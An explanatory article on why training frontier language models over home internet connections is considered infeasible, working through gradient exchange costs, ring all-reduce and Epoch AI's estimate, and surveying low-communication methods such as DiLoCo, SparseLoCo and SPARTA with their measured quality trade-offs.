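# Training frontier AI models over ordinary internet connections: why it is considered infeasible, and how model size changes the problem

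## What training chips send each other, and what an internet connection can carry

A large language model predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This takes thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Companies place these chips side by side in data centers because the chips must exchange data throughout the run. Decentralized training attempts the same work on machines that belong to many different people and communicate over ordinary internet connections. Many researchers consider this infeasible for a frontier model, meaning one whose training takes about as much computation as that of the largest models of its time. Their reasons start with what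 the chips send each other and how often.

### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle, the model processes a set of text, called a batch, and then its parameters are updated. Processing starts with the forward pass, in which the text enters the model's first layer as a grid of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own parameters and passes a new grid of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the software measures how far these predictions are from the actual text.

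The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. For each parameter, the software calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The list of these values is the gradient, with one value for each parameter. The software then completes the training step by adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe training a model of 8.6 billion parameters for 60,000 steps, with about 8.4 million tokens in each batch.

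Training on a single chip doesn't need a network. Developers use more chips because one would take far too long to process the training data and can't hold a large model. Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, not counting gradients and activations. The newest GPU from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory.

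Data parallelism shortens training by having each replica, a full copy of the model on one or more machines, process different text. The replicas then average their gradients so that they all apply the same update and remain identical. Engineers call this averaging an all-reduce, because every participant contributes its numbers and receives the combined result.

Pipeline parallelism deals with the shortage of memory by splitting the model's layers into consecutive stages on different machines. During the forward pass, each stage sends its activations to the next stage, which sends back the gradients for those activations during the backward pass.

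Tensor parallelism divides the calculation inside a single layer among several chips. Each chip then has only part of the layer's result, so the chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue.

Gradients and activations are therefore the two main kinds of traffic, and they differ in size and in how often they are sent. In the model that Avraham and colleagues describe, a full gradient at 32 bits per number is about 275 gigabits (34 gigabytes), and ordinary data parallelism exchanges it once per step. The activations for one sequence of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token, are 671 megabits (84 megabytes) at each boundary between stages. That is about 400 times smaller than the gradient, but each batch contains 2,048 sequences, and each sequence must cross every boundary twice, once in each direction.

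In large runs, engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where the links are fastest, because it requires the most communication. Pipeline stages can sit on different servers, and data parallelism uses the remaining capacity. To train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, Meta combined all three with a fourth method that divides long texts among chips.

### How fast the links are

A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency is the time even a tiny message takes to arrive. Chip makers usually quote bandwidth in bytes per second and add the two directions together, while internet providers quote bits per second for each direction separately. A byte is eight bits, so NVIDIA's figure of 3 terabytes per second for the links between its current Rubin GPUs amounts to 12 terabits per second each way. For the previous generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA quotes 1.8 terabytes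 per second, or 7.2 terabits each way. These links once connected only the eight GPUs in a server, but now connect up to 72 in a rack.

Connections between racks are slower. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports 800 gigabits per second per GPU in the company's newest data centers, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits for the Rubin generation. Microsoft has also laid private fiber between its sites but has not published the capacity. For connections between sites, the table uses the 10 to 100 gigabits per second per machine that *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives for earlier experiments with DiLoCo, a method of training with infrequent communication. Those figures come from a research setting, and a large company's dedicated lines may carry far more.

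The home figures are medians from Ookla, which runs Speedtest. The figures for good home fiber are for AT&T Fiber, which Ookla ranked as the fastest fixed network in the United States in the first half of 2026. Its speeds come from Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla: T-Mobile Receives Best Mobile Network* and its latency from RCR Wireless News' *Three takeaways from Ookla’s H2 2025 Connectivity Report*. The figures for a typical connection are US medians for the first quarter of 2026, reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla: U.S. dominates global WiFi 7*.

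| Link | Bandwidth in one direction | Latency | Time to send one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a server or rack | 12 Tbit/s per GPU | Microseconds | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Between servers in a data center | 0.8–1.6 Tbit/s per GPU | Microseconds | 5–10 milliseconds |
| Private fiber between data centers | 10–100 Gbit/s per machine | At least 11 ms there and back over 700 miles | 0.08–0.8 seconds |
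| Good home fiber | 375 Mbit/s down, 321 Mbit/s up | 18 ms | 25 seconds (upload) |
| Typical US home connection | 316 Mbit/s down, 68 Mbit/s up | 13–30 ms | 2 minutes (upload) |

Upload speed matters most in the last two rows, since every participant has to send data as well as receive it. A typical home upload is roughly 12,000 to 23,000 times slower than the link between two servers in a modern data center. Estimates of this gap vary with the hardware compared. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts it at 100 to 1,000 times, although the speeds it gives, 200 megabits and 500 gigabits per second, imply 2,500 times.

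Ookla's numbers may also overstate the quality of home connections. SpeedOf.Me, another testing service, found US median speeds of 143.5 megabits per second for downloads and 38.5 for uploads in the first half of 2026. It measured a latency of 30 milliseconds, compared with the 13 milliseconds that Ezee Fiber, an internet provider, cites from Ookla's data for February. But people who volunteer for a training run tend to have better connections than the median household. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, contributors had a median download speed of 703 megabits per second, partly because the organizers turned away anyone below 200.

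Faster equipment can raise bandwidth, but it can't reduce latency below the time a signal takes to cover the distance. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds each way, even on a straight cable. Chips inside a data center exchange messages so often that a few meters of cable matter, and Microsoft built its Atlanta site on two floors partly to shorten the cables. Home latency tests usually measure the trip to a nearby server, so they understate the delay between participants on different continents. Avraham and colleagues plan for round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

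The private-fiber row of the table describes distributed rather than decentralized training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" when one organization coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" when it runs on machines that a community contributes. Companies already do distributed training, and Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. The infeasibility argument is about decentralized training, which the last two rows of the table cover.

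### The argument and its critics

In its full form the argument has five premises.

1. Training traffic is large. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and activations add more traffic whenever the model spans several machines.
2. The traffic recurs at every step. Under the standard method no replica can begin the next step until the exchange is complete.
3. Home links are slow. They have thousands of times less bandwidth than the links for which engineers designed the standard method, and much higher latency.
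4. Home machines are unreliable. Owners switch them off and connections drop, while standard training software expects a fixed set of machines and stops when one disappears.
5. Larger models make all this worse, because they have more parameters and so more data to exchange.

The conclusion is that nobody can train a frontier model on scattered home computers.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, made most of this case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Erdil pointed to the fixed delay at every connection between chips, the limited speed of light in fiber and the volume of data, which grows with model size, and judged that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Long, who disputes this view, called it the consensus in 2024. The bandwidth premise also appears in technical surveys. *The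 Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, compares more than 400 gigabits per second in data centers with less than 10 over wide-area networks and concludes that chips on the slower networks will sit idle.

The critics largely agree that the standard method fails over the internet, but they reject the stronger claim that every method does. Long accepts that the bandwidth objection holds for existing methods moved to the internet unchanged. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model of 671 billion parameters by ordinary gradient averaging over a typical home upload connection would take 5,000 years. The critics argue that the first two premises describe a habit of data-center engineering, and that replicas can exchange less data, less often, with some loss of quality in the result. Long also disputes the fifth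 premise, arguing that pipeline parallelism communicates more efficiently as each machine holds more parameters.

A third claim, that nobody will assemble enough machines, is separate from the question of bandwidth and rests on a different kind of evidence. Epoch AI, for example, considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that decentralized projects will gather enough computing power this decade.

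Several of the critics have a commercial interest in the approach they defend. Long and the other *Agora* researchers work at Pluralis Research, which, like Prime Intellect and Nous Research, develops decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that six startups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million raised by Nous Research. This interest is a reason to trust the companies' measurements more than their forecasts. It does not refute the criticism, however, because Epoch AI has no such product, and academic groups have also published results in favor of training over slow networks. For instance, *SPICE* (2026), supported by French and Canadian public grants, obtained better models when each replica exchanged a small part of its parameters with many others than with fuller exchanges among fewer replicas.

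Whether frontier models can be trained over the internet also matters for regulation, because many proposals for monitoring AI development assume that frontier training needs large sites, which are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Training across several company-owned data centers would not change this much. The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough capacity for a frontier model, even spread over multiple locations. Epoch AI warns that regulators might have to scramble to catch up if thousands of privately owned computers could do the same work over the internet.

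## Averaging gradients after every step over a home connection

A short calculation shows that the standard method fails over the internet. Its main inputs are the size of the gradient, the speed of the connection and the number of steps. The result also depends on how the replicas average their gradients, because this determines how much data each node has to send.

### Ring all-reduce with four nodes

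If replicas sent their gradients to a central server to be averaged and sent back, the server's connection would have to carry every replica's gradient at every step. Ring all-reduce avoids this by sharing the work equally among the nodes. Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, assembled the method from existing techniques. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), it is one of the two common all-reduce methods in NCCL, NVIDIA's software library for communication between GPUs.

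Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and D, each hold a full replica and have just computed a gradient. They form a ring in which A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Each node cuts its gradient into four equal segments, and segment 1 covers the same parameters on every node.

In the first round, A sends its segment 1 to B, which adds it to its own segment 1. At the same time, B sends segment 2 to C, C sends segment 3 to D, and D sends segment 4 to A. In the second round, each node passes on the sum it just computed, so C receives the sum of A's and B's segment 1 and adds its own. After the third round, D has the complete total for segment 1, A for segment 2, B for segment 3, and C for segment 4.

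Each node now has the completed sums for one quarter of the gradient, and three more rounds copy the quarters to the other nodes. D sends segment 1 to A, A forwards it to B, and B forwards it to C, while the other segments travel in the same way. Each node then divides the sums by four to get the average.

| Round | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Receiving node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
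| 1 | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to A | Adds |
| 2 | B to C | C to D | D to A | A to B | Adds |
| 3 | C to D | D to A | A to B | B to C | Adds |
| 4 | D to A | A to B | B to C | C to D | Copies |
| 5 | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to A | Copies |
| 6 | B to C | C to D | D to A | A to B | Copies |

Each node sends one segment per round for six rounds, and a segment is a quarter of the gradient, so each node sends 1.5 times the gradient's size. With R replicas there are 2(R − 1) rounds, and each segment is 1/R of the gradient:

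data sent per node = 2(R − 1)/R × gradient size

The factor is 1 for two replicas, 1.75 for eight and 1.98 for a hundred. It stays below 2, so adding replicas to a large run barely changes the traffic per node. Each node receives as much as it sends, but it can do both at once, so the slower upload speed determines how long the exchange takes.

Rearranging the messages would not reduce the total. Patarasuk and Yuan proved that averaging a single number across R nodes takes at least 2(R − 1) messages. Roughly speaking, R − 1 messages bring the contributions together and R − 1 pass the result to everyone else. The ring divides this minimum equally among the nodes, so with any unequal division at least one node would send more than it does in the ring. If that node were a central server with a very fast connection, each home node would upload its gradient once instead of almost twice, which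 would roughly halve the times calculated below.

### How latency adds up

A node can't forward a segment that has not arrived yet, so every round adds the latency of a link. De Sensi, Bonato and colleagues (2024), in *Swing*, use the customary model, in which a message takes a fixed latency plus a time proportional to its size. For the ring, this gives:

exchange time = 2(R − 1) × latency + 2(R − 1)/R × gradient size ÷ upload speed

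*Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments* reports measured delays of 24 to 235 milliseconds between Amazon cloud sites on three continents. At 100 milliseconds per round, a ring of four replicas waits 0.6 seconds because of latency, a ring of 100 about 20 seconds, and a ring of 1,000 more than three minutes. More bandwidth doesn't shorten these waits. NVIDIA's library would lengthen them, because it moves data through buffers of a few megabytes and must complete all the rounds for one load before it starts the next, so a large gradient would incur the latency many times.

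However, this build-up comes from the ring, not from averaging in general. De Sensi and colleagues describe alternatives that need only about 2 log₂ R rounds, with each node exchanging data with a different partner in each round. For 1,024 replicas that is 20 rounds, or two seconds at 100 milliseconds per round. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (Träff, 2024) shows that an algorithm can use a logarithmic number of rounds and still send the minimum amount of data.

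The ring remains popular in data centers because neighbors exchange data without competing for the same links. Patarasuk and Yuan found that on a cluster of 128 processors, it was faster than the older method once the data exceeded 256 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a gradient. Over the internet, a different all-reduce method can remove most of the accumulated latency, but it can't reduce the amount of data.

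### Epoch AI's 5,000 years

Epoch AI modeled its example on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens and, for most of the run, batches of 15,360 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, or about 63 million tokens. The home connection in the example uploads 60 megabits per second, slightly less than the US median. The full calculation is:

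1. Number of steps: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000.
2. Size of the gradient: 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ≈ 21.5 terabits, or 2.7 terabytes.
3. Data sent per step: 2 × 21.5 ≈ 43 terabits.
4. Time per step: 43 terabits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days.
5. Time for the run: 235,000 steps × 8.3 days ≈ 1.95 million days, or 5,300 years.

Epoch AI rounds these results to 8 days and 5,000 years. It attributes the factor of 2 to "uplink and downlink", but a home connection can send and receive at the same time. In a ring, the factor comes from the two halves of the all-reduce, which first adds the gradients and then copies the sums to every machine. DeepSeek also took a few percent more steps than this estimate assumes, because it used smaller batches for the first 469 billion tokens. Neither point changes the conclusion. Latency is negligible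 compared with an eight-day transfer.

The number of volunteers has almost no effect on the 5,300 years, all of which is time spent sending data. More replicas divide the computing among more machines, but each machine still has to send nearly twice the full gradient. A thousand participants would therefore be no faster than a hundred, and better chips wouldn't help either.

Epoch AI also calculated how large a model could be if each exchange had to finish in ten minutes. The same connection sends 36 gigabits in that time. Dividing by 2 and then by 32 bits per parameter gives about 560 million parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size. Ten minutes per step is a generous limit, since the exchanges alone would take four and a half years in a run with 235,000 steps.

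The 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues describe is a less extreme case. Averaging its full gradient over good home fiber, with an upload speed of 321 megabits per second, would take 29 minutes each time, or more than three years over 60,000 steps. The actual run used a different method and took 40 days.

### How a data center meets the same demand

Finishing Epoch AI's example in 90 days would leave 33 seconds for each step. To send 43 terabits in that time, each replica would need an upload speed of 1.3 terabits per second, about 22,000 times that of the home connection. Even that speed would be enough only if the exchange could take up the whole step.

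The fastest links between servers now reach this speed for a single GPU. Slower links were enough for DeepSeek because it spread each replica over many GPUs. Its cluster had 2,048 GPUs, connected by links of 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and split most of the parameters in each stage among 64 GPUs, so a full copy of those parameters occupied 1,024 GPUs.

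If the model were divided evenly, each of the 1,024 GPUs would hold about 655 million parameters and would need to average gradients only for that share, with the GPUs that hold the same share in other replicas. Averaging them means sending 42 gigabits (the share sent twice, at 32 bits per parameter), which takes about a tenth of a second on a 400-gigabit link. DeepSeek's actual layout kept more copies of some parts of the model than of others, so the real traffic varied. But together the 1,024 links can carry about 410 terabits per second, more than 300 times the required 1.3.

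By coincidence, each GPU's share is close to the 600 million parameters that Epoch AI estimates a home connection can transfer in ten minutes. A data center can split the gradient across many connections, whereas each replica in Epoch AI's example has only one.

### When the chips sit idle

A slow exchange matters because chips may have nothing to do until it ends. Camilli, in *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis that builds on an earlier Epoch AI model, divides each step into computing time and synchronization time. If the two don't overlap, the wasted share is:

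idle share = exchange time ÷ (computing time + exchange time)

For training across linked data centers, Camilli allows the gradient exchange to take at most 5 percent of each step. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so a batch of 63 million tokens takes 11.3 GPU-hours, or 20 seconds on its cluster of 2,048 GPUs. An exchange lasting a tenth of a second would take about half a percent of the step, well under Camilli's limit.

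Home participants have far fewer chips, so they would also compute more slowly. Suppose 100 participants each had one GPU of the type DeepSeek used, with enough memory for the whole model. Each would compute for about 7 minutes per step and then wait 8.2 days. With only two participants, each would compute for 5.7 hours and wait 4.1 days, so the GPUs would still be idle 95 percent of the time.

Slower chips sit idle for a smaller share of the time, because they take longer to compute between exchanges. A low idle share therefore means that the connection wastes little of the chips' time, but the run may still take too long to be useful.

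Data-center software reduces waiting by computing and communicating at the same time. Because the backward pass starts with the last layers, the software can average their gradients while the chips are still working on earlier layers. Camilli describes how PyTorch, a widely used training framework, collects gradients into blocks and sends each block as soon as it is complete.

If computation and communication overlap perfectly, a step takes as long as the slower of the two, instead of their sum. This at most halves the length of a step, and only when both take equally long. For the 100 participants above, it would save no more than 7 minutes out of 8.2 days. Avraham and colleagues also conclude that overlap stops working on links this slow. They note that training would still progress correctly, but too slowly to be practical.

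### Smaller numbers, larger batches and faster lines

Sending each gradient value in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the traffic but increases rounding errors. Meta kept 32 bits for this operation when it trained Llama 3.

A larger batch reduces the number of exchanges without making each one larger, because the gradient stays the same size however much text the batch contains. But beyond the critical batch size, additional text improves each update less and less. Camilli uses a rule in which this limit grows with the square root of the training set and reaches 1.13 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the same rule gives about 97 million, only 1.5 times the batch that DeepSeek used.

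The table applies these changes to Epoch AI's example, counting only the time spent sending data.

| Change | Time per exchange | Exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 days | 235,000 | 5,300 years |
| 16-bit numbers | 4.1 days | 235,000 | 2,700 years |
| Batch of 97 million tokens | 8.3 days | 153,000 | 3,500 years |
| Good home fiber (321 Mbit/s upload) | 1.5 days | 235,000 | 1,000 years |
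| 1 Gbit/s upload | 12 hours | 235,000 | 320 years |
| 16-bit numbers, larger batch and 1 Gbit/s upload | 6 hours | 153,000 | 100 years |

Even the combination in the last row is about 400 times too slow to finish in 90 days. The batch limit is the least certain input, since rules for the critical batch size are rough, and Epoch AI's newer work assumes a different relationship between that size and the size of the training set. But with a batch ten times as large as DeepSeek's and nothing else changed, training would still take more than 500 years.

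### What the calculation assumes

The calculation shows that standard data parallelism can't train a model of this size over home connections in a useful amount of time. It assumes that every node holds a full copy of the model and that the nodes exchange every gradient value at full precision after each step.

If 1,024 home nodes shared each replica, as DeepSeek's GPUs did, each node could send its share of the gradient over its own connection in about 12 minutes. All the exchanges would then take a little over five years instead of 5,300. Home participants would have to divide the model anyway, because its parameters need 1.3 terabytes of memory even at two bytes each. However, they would then also have to send one another activations, which this calculation leaves out.

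Patarasuk and Yuan's minimum applies to a single all-reduce of uncompressed data, and it doesn't determine how often replicas must perform one. Methods that compress the updates or let each replica take many steps between exchanges are therefore consistent with their proof.

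## Exchanging updates less often and in compressed form

The 5,300 years in Epoch AI's example consist of 235,000 exchanges that take 8.3 days each. Developers can shorten this time by reducing the number of exchanges, the size of each one, or both. The best-known way to reduce the number is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Many later methods add compression to DiLoCo or change what the replicas send.

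### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging, an older technique for training one model on data held by many separate devices. The replicas repeat the following round:

1. All R replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H local steps on its own text, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the most common rule for turning gradients into parameter changes.
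3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to get its net change: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The replicas average their changes with an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) ÷ R.
5. Each replica applies Δ to θ as if it were a gradient. This is the outer update.
6. The result becomes the new θ, and the next round begins.

Step 3 subtracts the new parameters from the old ones because a gradient points toward greater error, and the update moves in the opposite direction. If the outer update only subtracted Δ from θ, it would give the average of the replicas' parameters. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. In the 2023 tests, momentum produced better models than plain averaging.

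Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism, because the net change has one number per parameter no matter how many steps it covers. Total traffic falls because exchanges happen less often. With 500 local steps between exchanges, Epoch AI's example would need 470 exchanges, and sending the data would take 10.6 years instead of 5,300.

### Why the result differs from ordinary training

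In ordinary data parallelism, the replicas stay identical, so their average gradient equals the one a single machine would compute from the whole batch. DiLoCo's replicas share the same parameters only for the first local step, after which each one computes gradients for a slightly different model.

An example with a single parameter shows the effect. The parameter starts at 1, and each step subtracts half the gradient. The gradient equals the parameter's current value on replica A's text and is always zero on replica B's. If the replicas average their gradients at every step, the parameter falls to 0.75 and then to 0.5625. If they instead take two local steps before averaging their parameters, A's copy falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25 while B's stays at 1, and the average is 0.625.

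Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) note in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that DiLoCo's average change is generally not the gradient of any function. The usual guarantees for gradient descent therefore don't carry over automatically, and researchers have to measure how much the method reduces model quality.

### Sending fewer bits and fewer entries

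Compression makes each exchange smaller, most simply by rounding every number to fewer bits. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent each entry of the net change in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. Each entry can therefore have only a few sizes, all powers of two. The receiving machines add the values in 32 bits to keep the sum stable. The researchers found no sign that this made the models worse, even at a billion parameters.

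Using 4 bits per number instead of 32 reduces the data eightfold. Epoch AI says that 8-bit and 4-bit numbers reduce it by a factor of 2 to 4 relative to 32 bits, but that is the reduction relative to 16 bits.

Another approach, called top-k sparsification, sends only the largest entries. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which combines top-k sparsification with local steps and 2-bit numbers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the version that the company Covenant AI used for a 72-billion-parameter model. This version divides each parameter matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 entries and selects the largest entries in each block.

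The sender must also include each entry's position. A position among 4,096 entries takes 12 bits, so each 2-bit value takes 14 bits in total. If a replica sends 128 entries per block, or about 3 percent, the message is 1,792 bits, about 73 times smaller than the 131,072 bits for the full block at 32 bits per entry. Most of the message still consists of positions.

Sparse messages are harder to average. Different replicas select different entries, so a partial sum would gain entries as it moved around a ring. The simplest alternative is for each replica to download every other replica's messages, but then the amount it downloads grows with the number of replicas.

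PowerSGD avoids this problem by approximating each gradient matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, two factors with 64 columns each together contain 655,000 numbers instead of 26 million, a 40-fold reduction. The replicas can average the factors with an ordinary all-reduce. Avraham and colleagues used PowerSGD in an earlier run, Node0. They later replaced it because it still required an exchange at every step, and waiting for these exchanges had become a bigger problem than the volume of data.

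### Error feedback

A replica that always discards small entries may never pass on a change that is small but consistent. Error feedback prevents this by storing whatever the replica left out and adding it to the next change. In the form that *Covenant-72B* gives, each round has three calculations:

- candidate = β × stored remainder + new change
- message = largest entries of the candidate, rounded to a few bits
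- new remainder = candidate − message

Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 every round and the replica sends only entries of at least 1. With β = 1, the candidate grows from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, so the replica sends it in the fourth round. If β is less than 1, old remainders fade. The remainder also includes rounding errors, because the replica calculates it after rounding.

Adding these techniques without changing DiLoCo itself doesn't work. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reports that DiLoCo with top-k selection failed both with and without error feedback. According to *SPICE*, SparseLoCo replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum with error feedback, since the stored remainder also carries past changes forward. SparseLoCo achieved a lower loss (the error in predicting text) than DiLoCo with 15, 30, 50 and 100 local steps, and 2-bit rounding caused no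 measurable harm.

### Streaming DiLoCo

With ordinary DiLoCo, the connection is idle for H steps and must then carry one large transfer while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the transfer out by dividing the model's layers into fragments that are exchanged on separate schedules. With 100 local steps and two fragments, the replicas exchange the first fragment after steps 100 and 200, and the second after steps 150 and 250. The total traffic stays the same, but the largest single transfer shrinks. In a 108-layer model, a three-layer fragment is one thirty-sixth of the whole.

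Replicas also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives a few steps later, each replica mixes it with its own newer version. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, chips could spend 95 percent of their time computing with 1 to 5 gigabits per second between sites. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 gigabits per second for the same result with a model of 1 billion parameters, and 300 with one of 100 billion. The training tests were smaller, with two replicas and models of 35 million to 4 billion parameters.

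Streaming also reduces the extra memory DiLoCo needs. Ordinary training with Adam stores three numbers per parameter, the parameter itself and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the starting parameters and the outer momentum, which makes five. Streaming DiLoCo needs the two extra numbers for only one fragment at a time, so those for the other fragments can stay in the computer's main memory. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the extra GPU memory over ordinary training falls from 66 percent to about 2 percent.

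*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a test of this method's overlap without its fragments, on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with an exchange every 100 steps, and after about 500 with an exchange every 30. The fragments therefore seem crucial for keeping training stable when the overlap is used.

Overlapping communication with training is also of limited use on slow links. Streaming DiLoCo recommends an overlap of at most five steps, which is under three minutes at the 33 seconds per step of a 90-day run. In Epoch AI's example, exchanging the whole model over a home connection would take a day even at 4 bits per number.

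### Averaging a small share of the parameters

In SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging), the replicas average their parameters instead of their gradients. After each local step, they average a random 5 percent of the parameters and keep their own values for the rest. Over many rounds, they average every parameter.

Avraham and colleagues explain that parameters suit slow links better than gradients do because parameters change slowly. Gradients vary sharply from one step to the next, so an old gradient is of little use, but a parameter average from several steps ago is still close to the current one. AsyncSPARTA therefore lets replicas continue training while the average is being sent.

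The difficulty is that a replica has taken further steps by the time the average arrives. Overwriting its parameters with the average would erase that progress. Avraham and colleagues instead apply only the difference between the average and what the replica originally sent:

new value = current value + (average − value sent)

If a replica sent 1.0, has since moved to 1.2 and receives an average of 0.9, the new value is 1.1.

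Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncMesh*, measured how much such a correction matters. Their correction uses a running average of earlier parameter movements to estimate how far the parameters have moved during the delay. They trained a model of 163 million parameters with two replicas, each divided into four pipeline stages, and a delay of ten steps. On text from Wikipedia, perplexity was 21.23 for fully synchronous training, 24.80 for AsyncSPARTA without a correction, and 21.14 with one. Perplexity measures prediction error as roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The correction also worked for a model of 1 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 19.53 compared with 19.62 for synchronous training.

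Training with this method did not converge with a delay of 100 steps, and it broke down when the replicas averaged 40 percent or more of the parameters at a time. Rounding the exchanged values to 8 bits did no harm.

Ajanthan and colleagues estimate that a connection of 100 megabits per second could support 1.5 billion parameters per pipeline stage. They assume each step takes one second and allow 50 seconds for each exchange, because the method tolerated a delay of 50 steps. But by default their replicas began a new exchange after every step, so 50 exchanges would be under way at once and would have to share the connection. The estimate holds only if the replicas start an exchange about every 50 steps, but the paper reports reasonable results for an interval of ten steps.

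The run that Avraham and colleagues describe avoided this problem. Its replicas started a round every 20 steps, and rounds never overlapped. Each round covered the next 5 percent of the parameters, so the replicas averaged every parameter once per 400 steps. For a single layer block of 310 million parameters, a round involved about 0.5 gigabits instead of 10.

### What the first DiLoCo tests measured

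The 2023 paper is the source of the often-repeated claim that DiLoCo matches ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Its main experiment used a model of 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Douillard and colleagues first trained the model normally for 24,000 steps, then continued for 64,000 steps with eight replicas that exchanged updates every 500 steps.

| Training method | Computation and data | Perplexity |
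|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training with eight times the batch size | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 15.02 |
| Ordinary training with eight times as many steps | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary training with a larger batch, which takes about the same time if communication delays are ignored. It did worse than ordinary training that used the same amount of computation to run more steps in sequence, which takes eight times as long. The researchers tuned DiLoCo's outer update but left the other settings unchanged, so the large-batch run might have done better with its own tuning.

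Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by a modest 2.9 percent. Going from eight replicas to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, although it used eight times as much computation. Each additional replica in these tests had its own extra data, so the results don't show what happens when more replicas divide a fixed amount of work.

### Dividing a fixed amount of work

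Charles and colleagues, also at Google, addressed this question two years later. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas and an exchange every 30 steps. They trained each model size on the same total amount of text, generally 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of replicas. They searched for the best settings in each case, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas.

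The table gives some of the resulting losses. Loss falls slowly as models grow. In the researchers' formula for a single replica, it is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0961. Computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models are also trained on more text. Making up for a loss that is 1 percent higher therefore takes about 23 percent more computation. The last column applies this conversion to the difference between one replica and eight.

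| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Computation to offset 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 | 1.95× |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.51× |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.42× |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.35× |
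| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – | – |

DiLoCo with one replica does slightly better than ordinary training, even though it saves no communication. Part of DiLoCo's good performance therefore comes from its outer momentum rather than from distributing the work. Comparing DiLoCo with eight replicas to DiLoCo with one isolates the performance lost by dividing the work.

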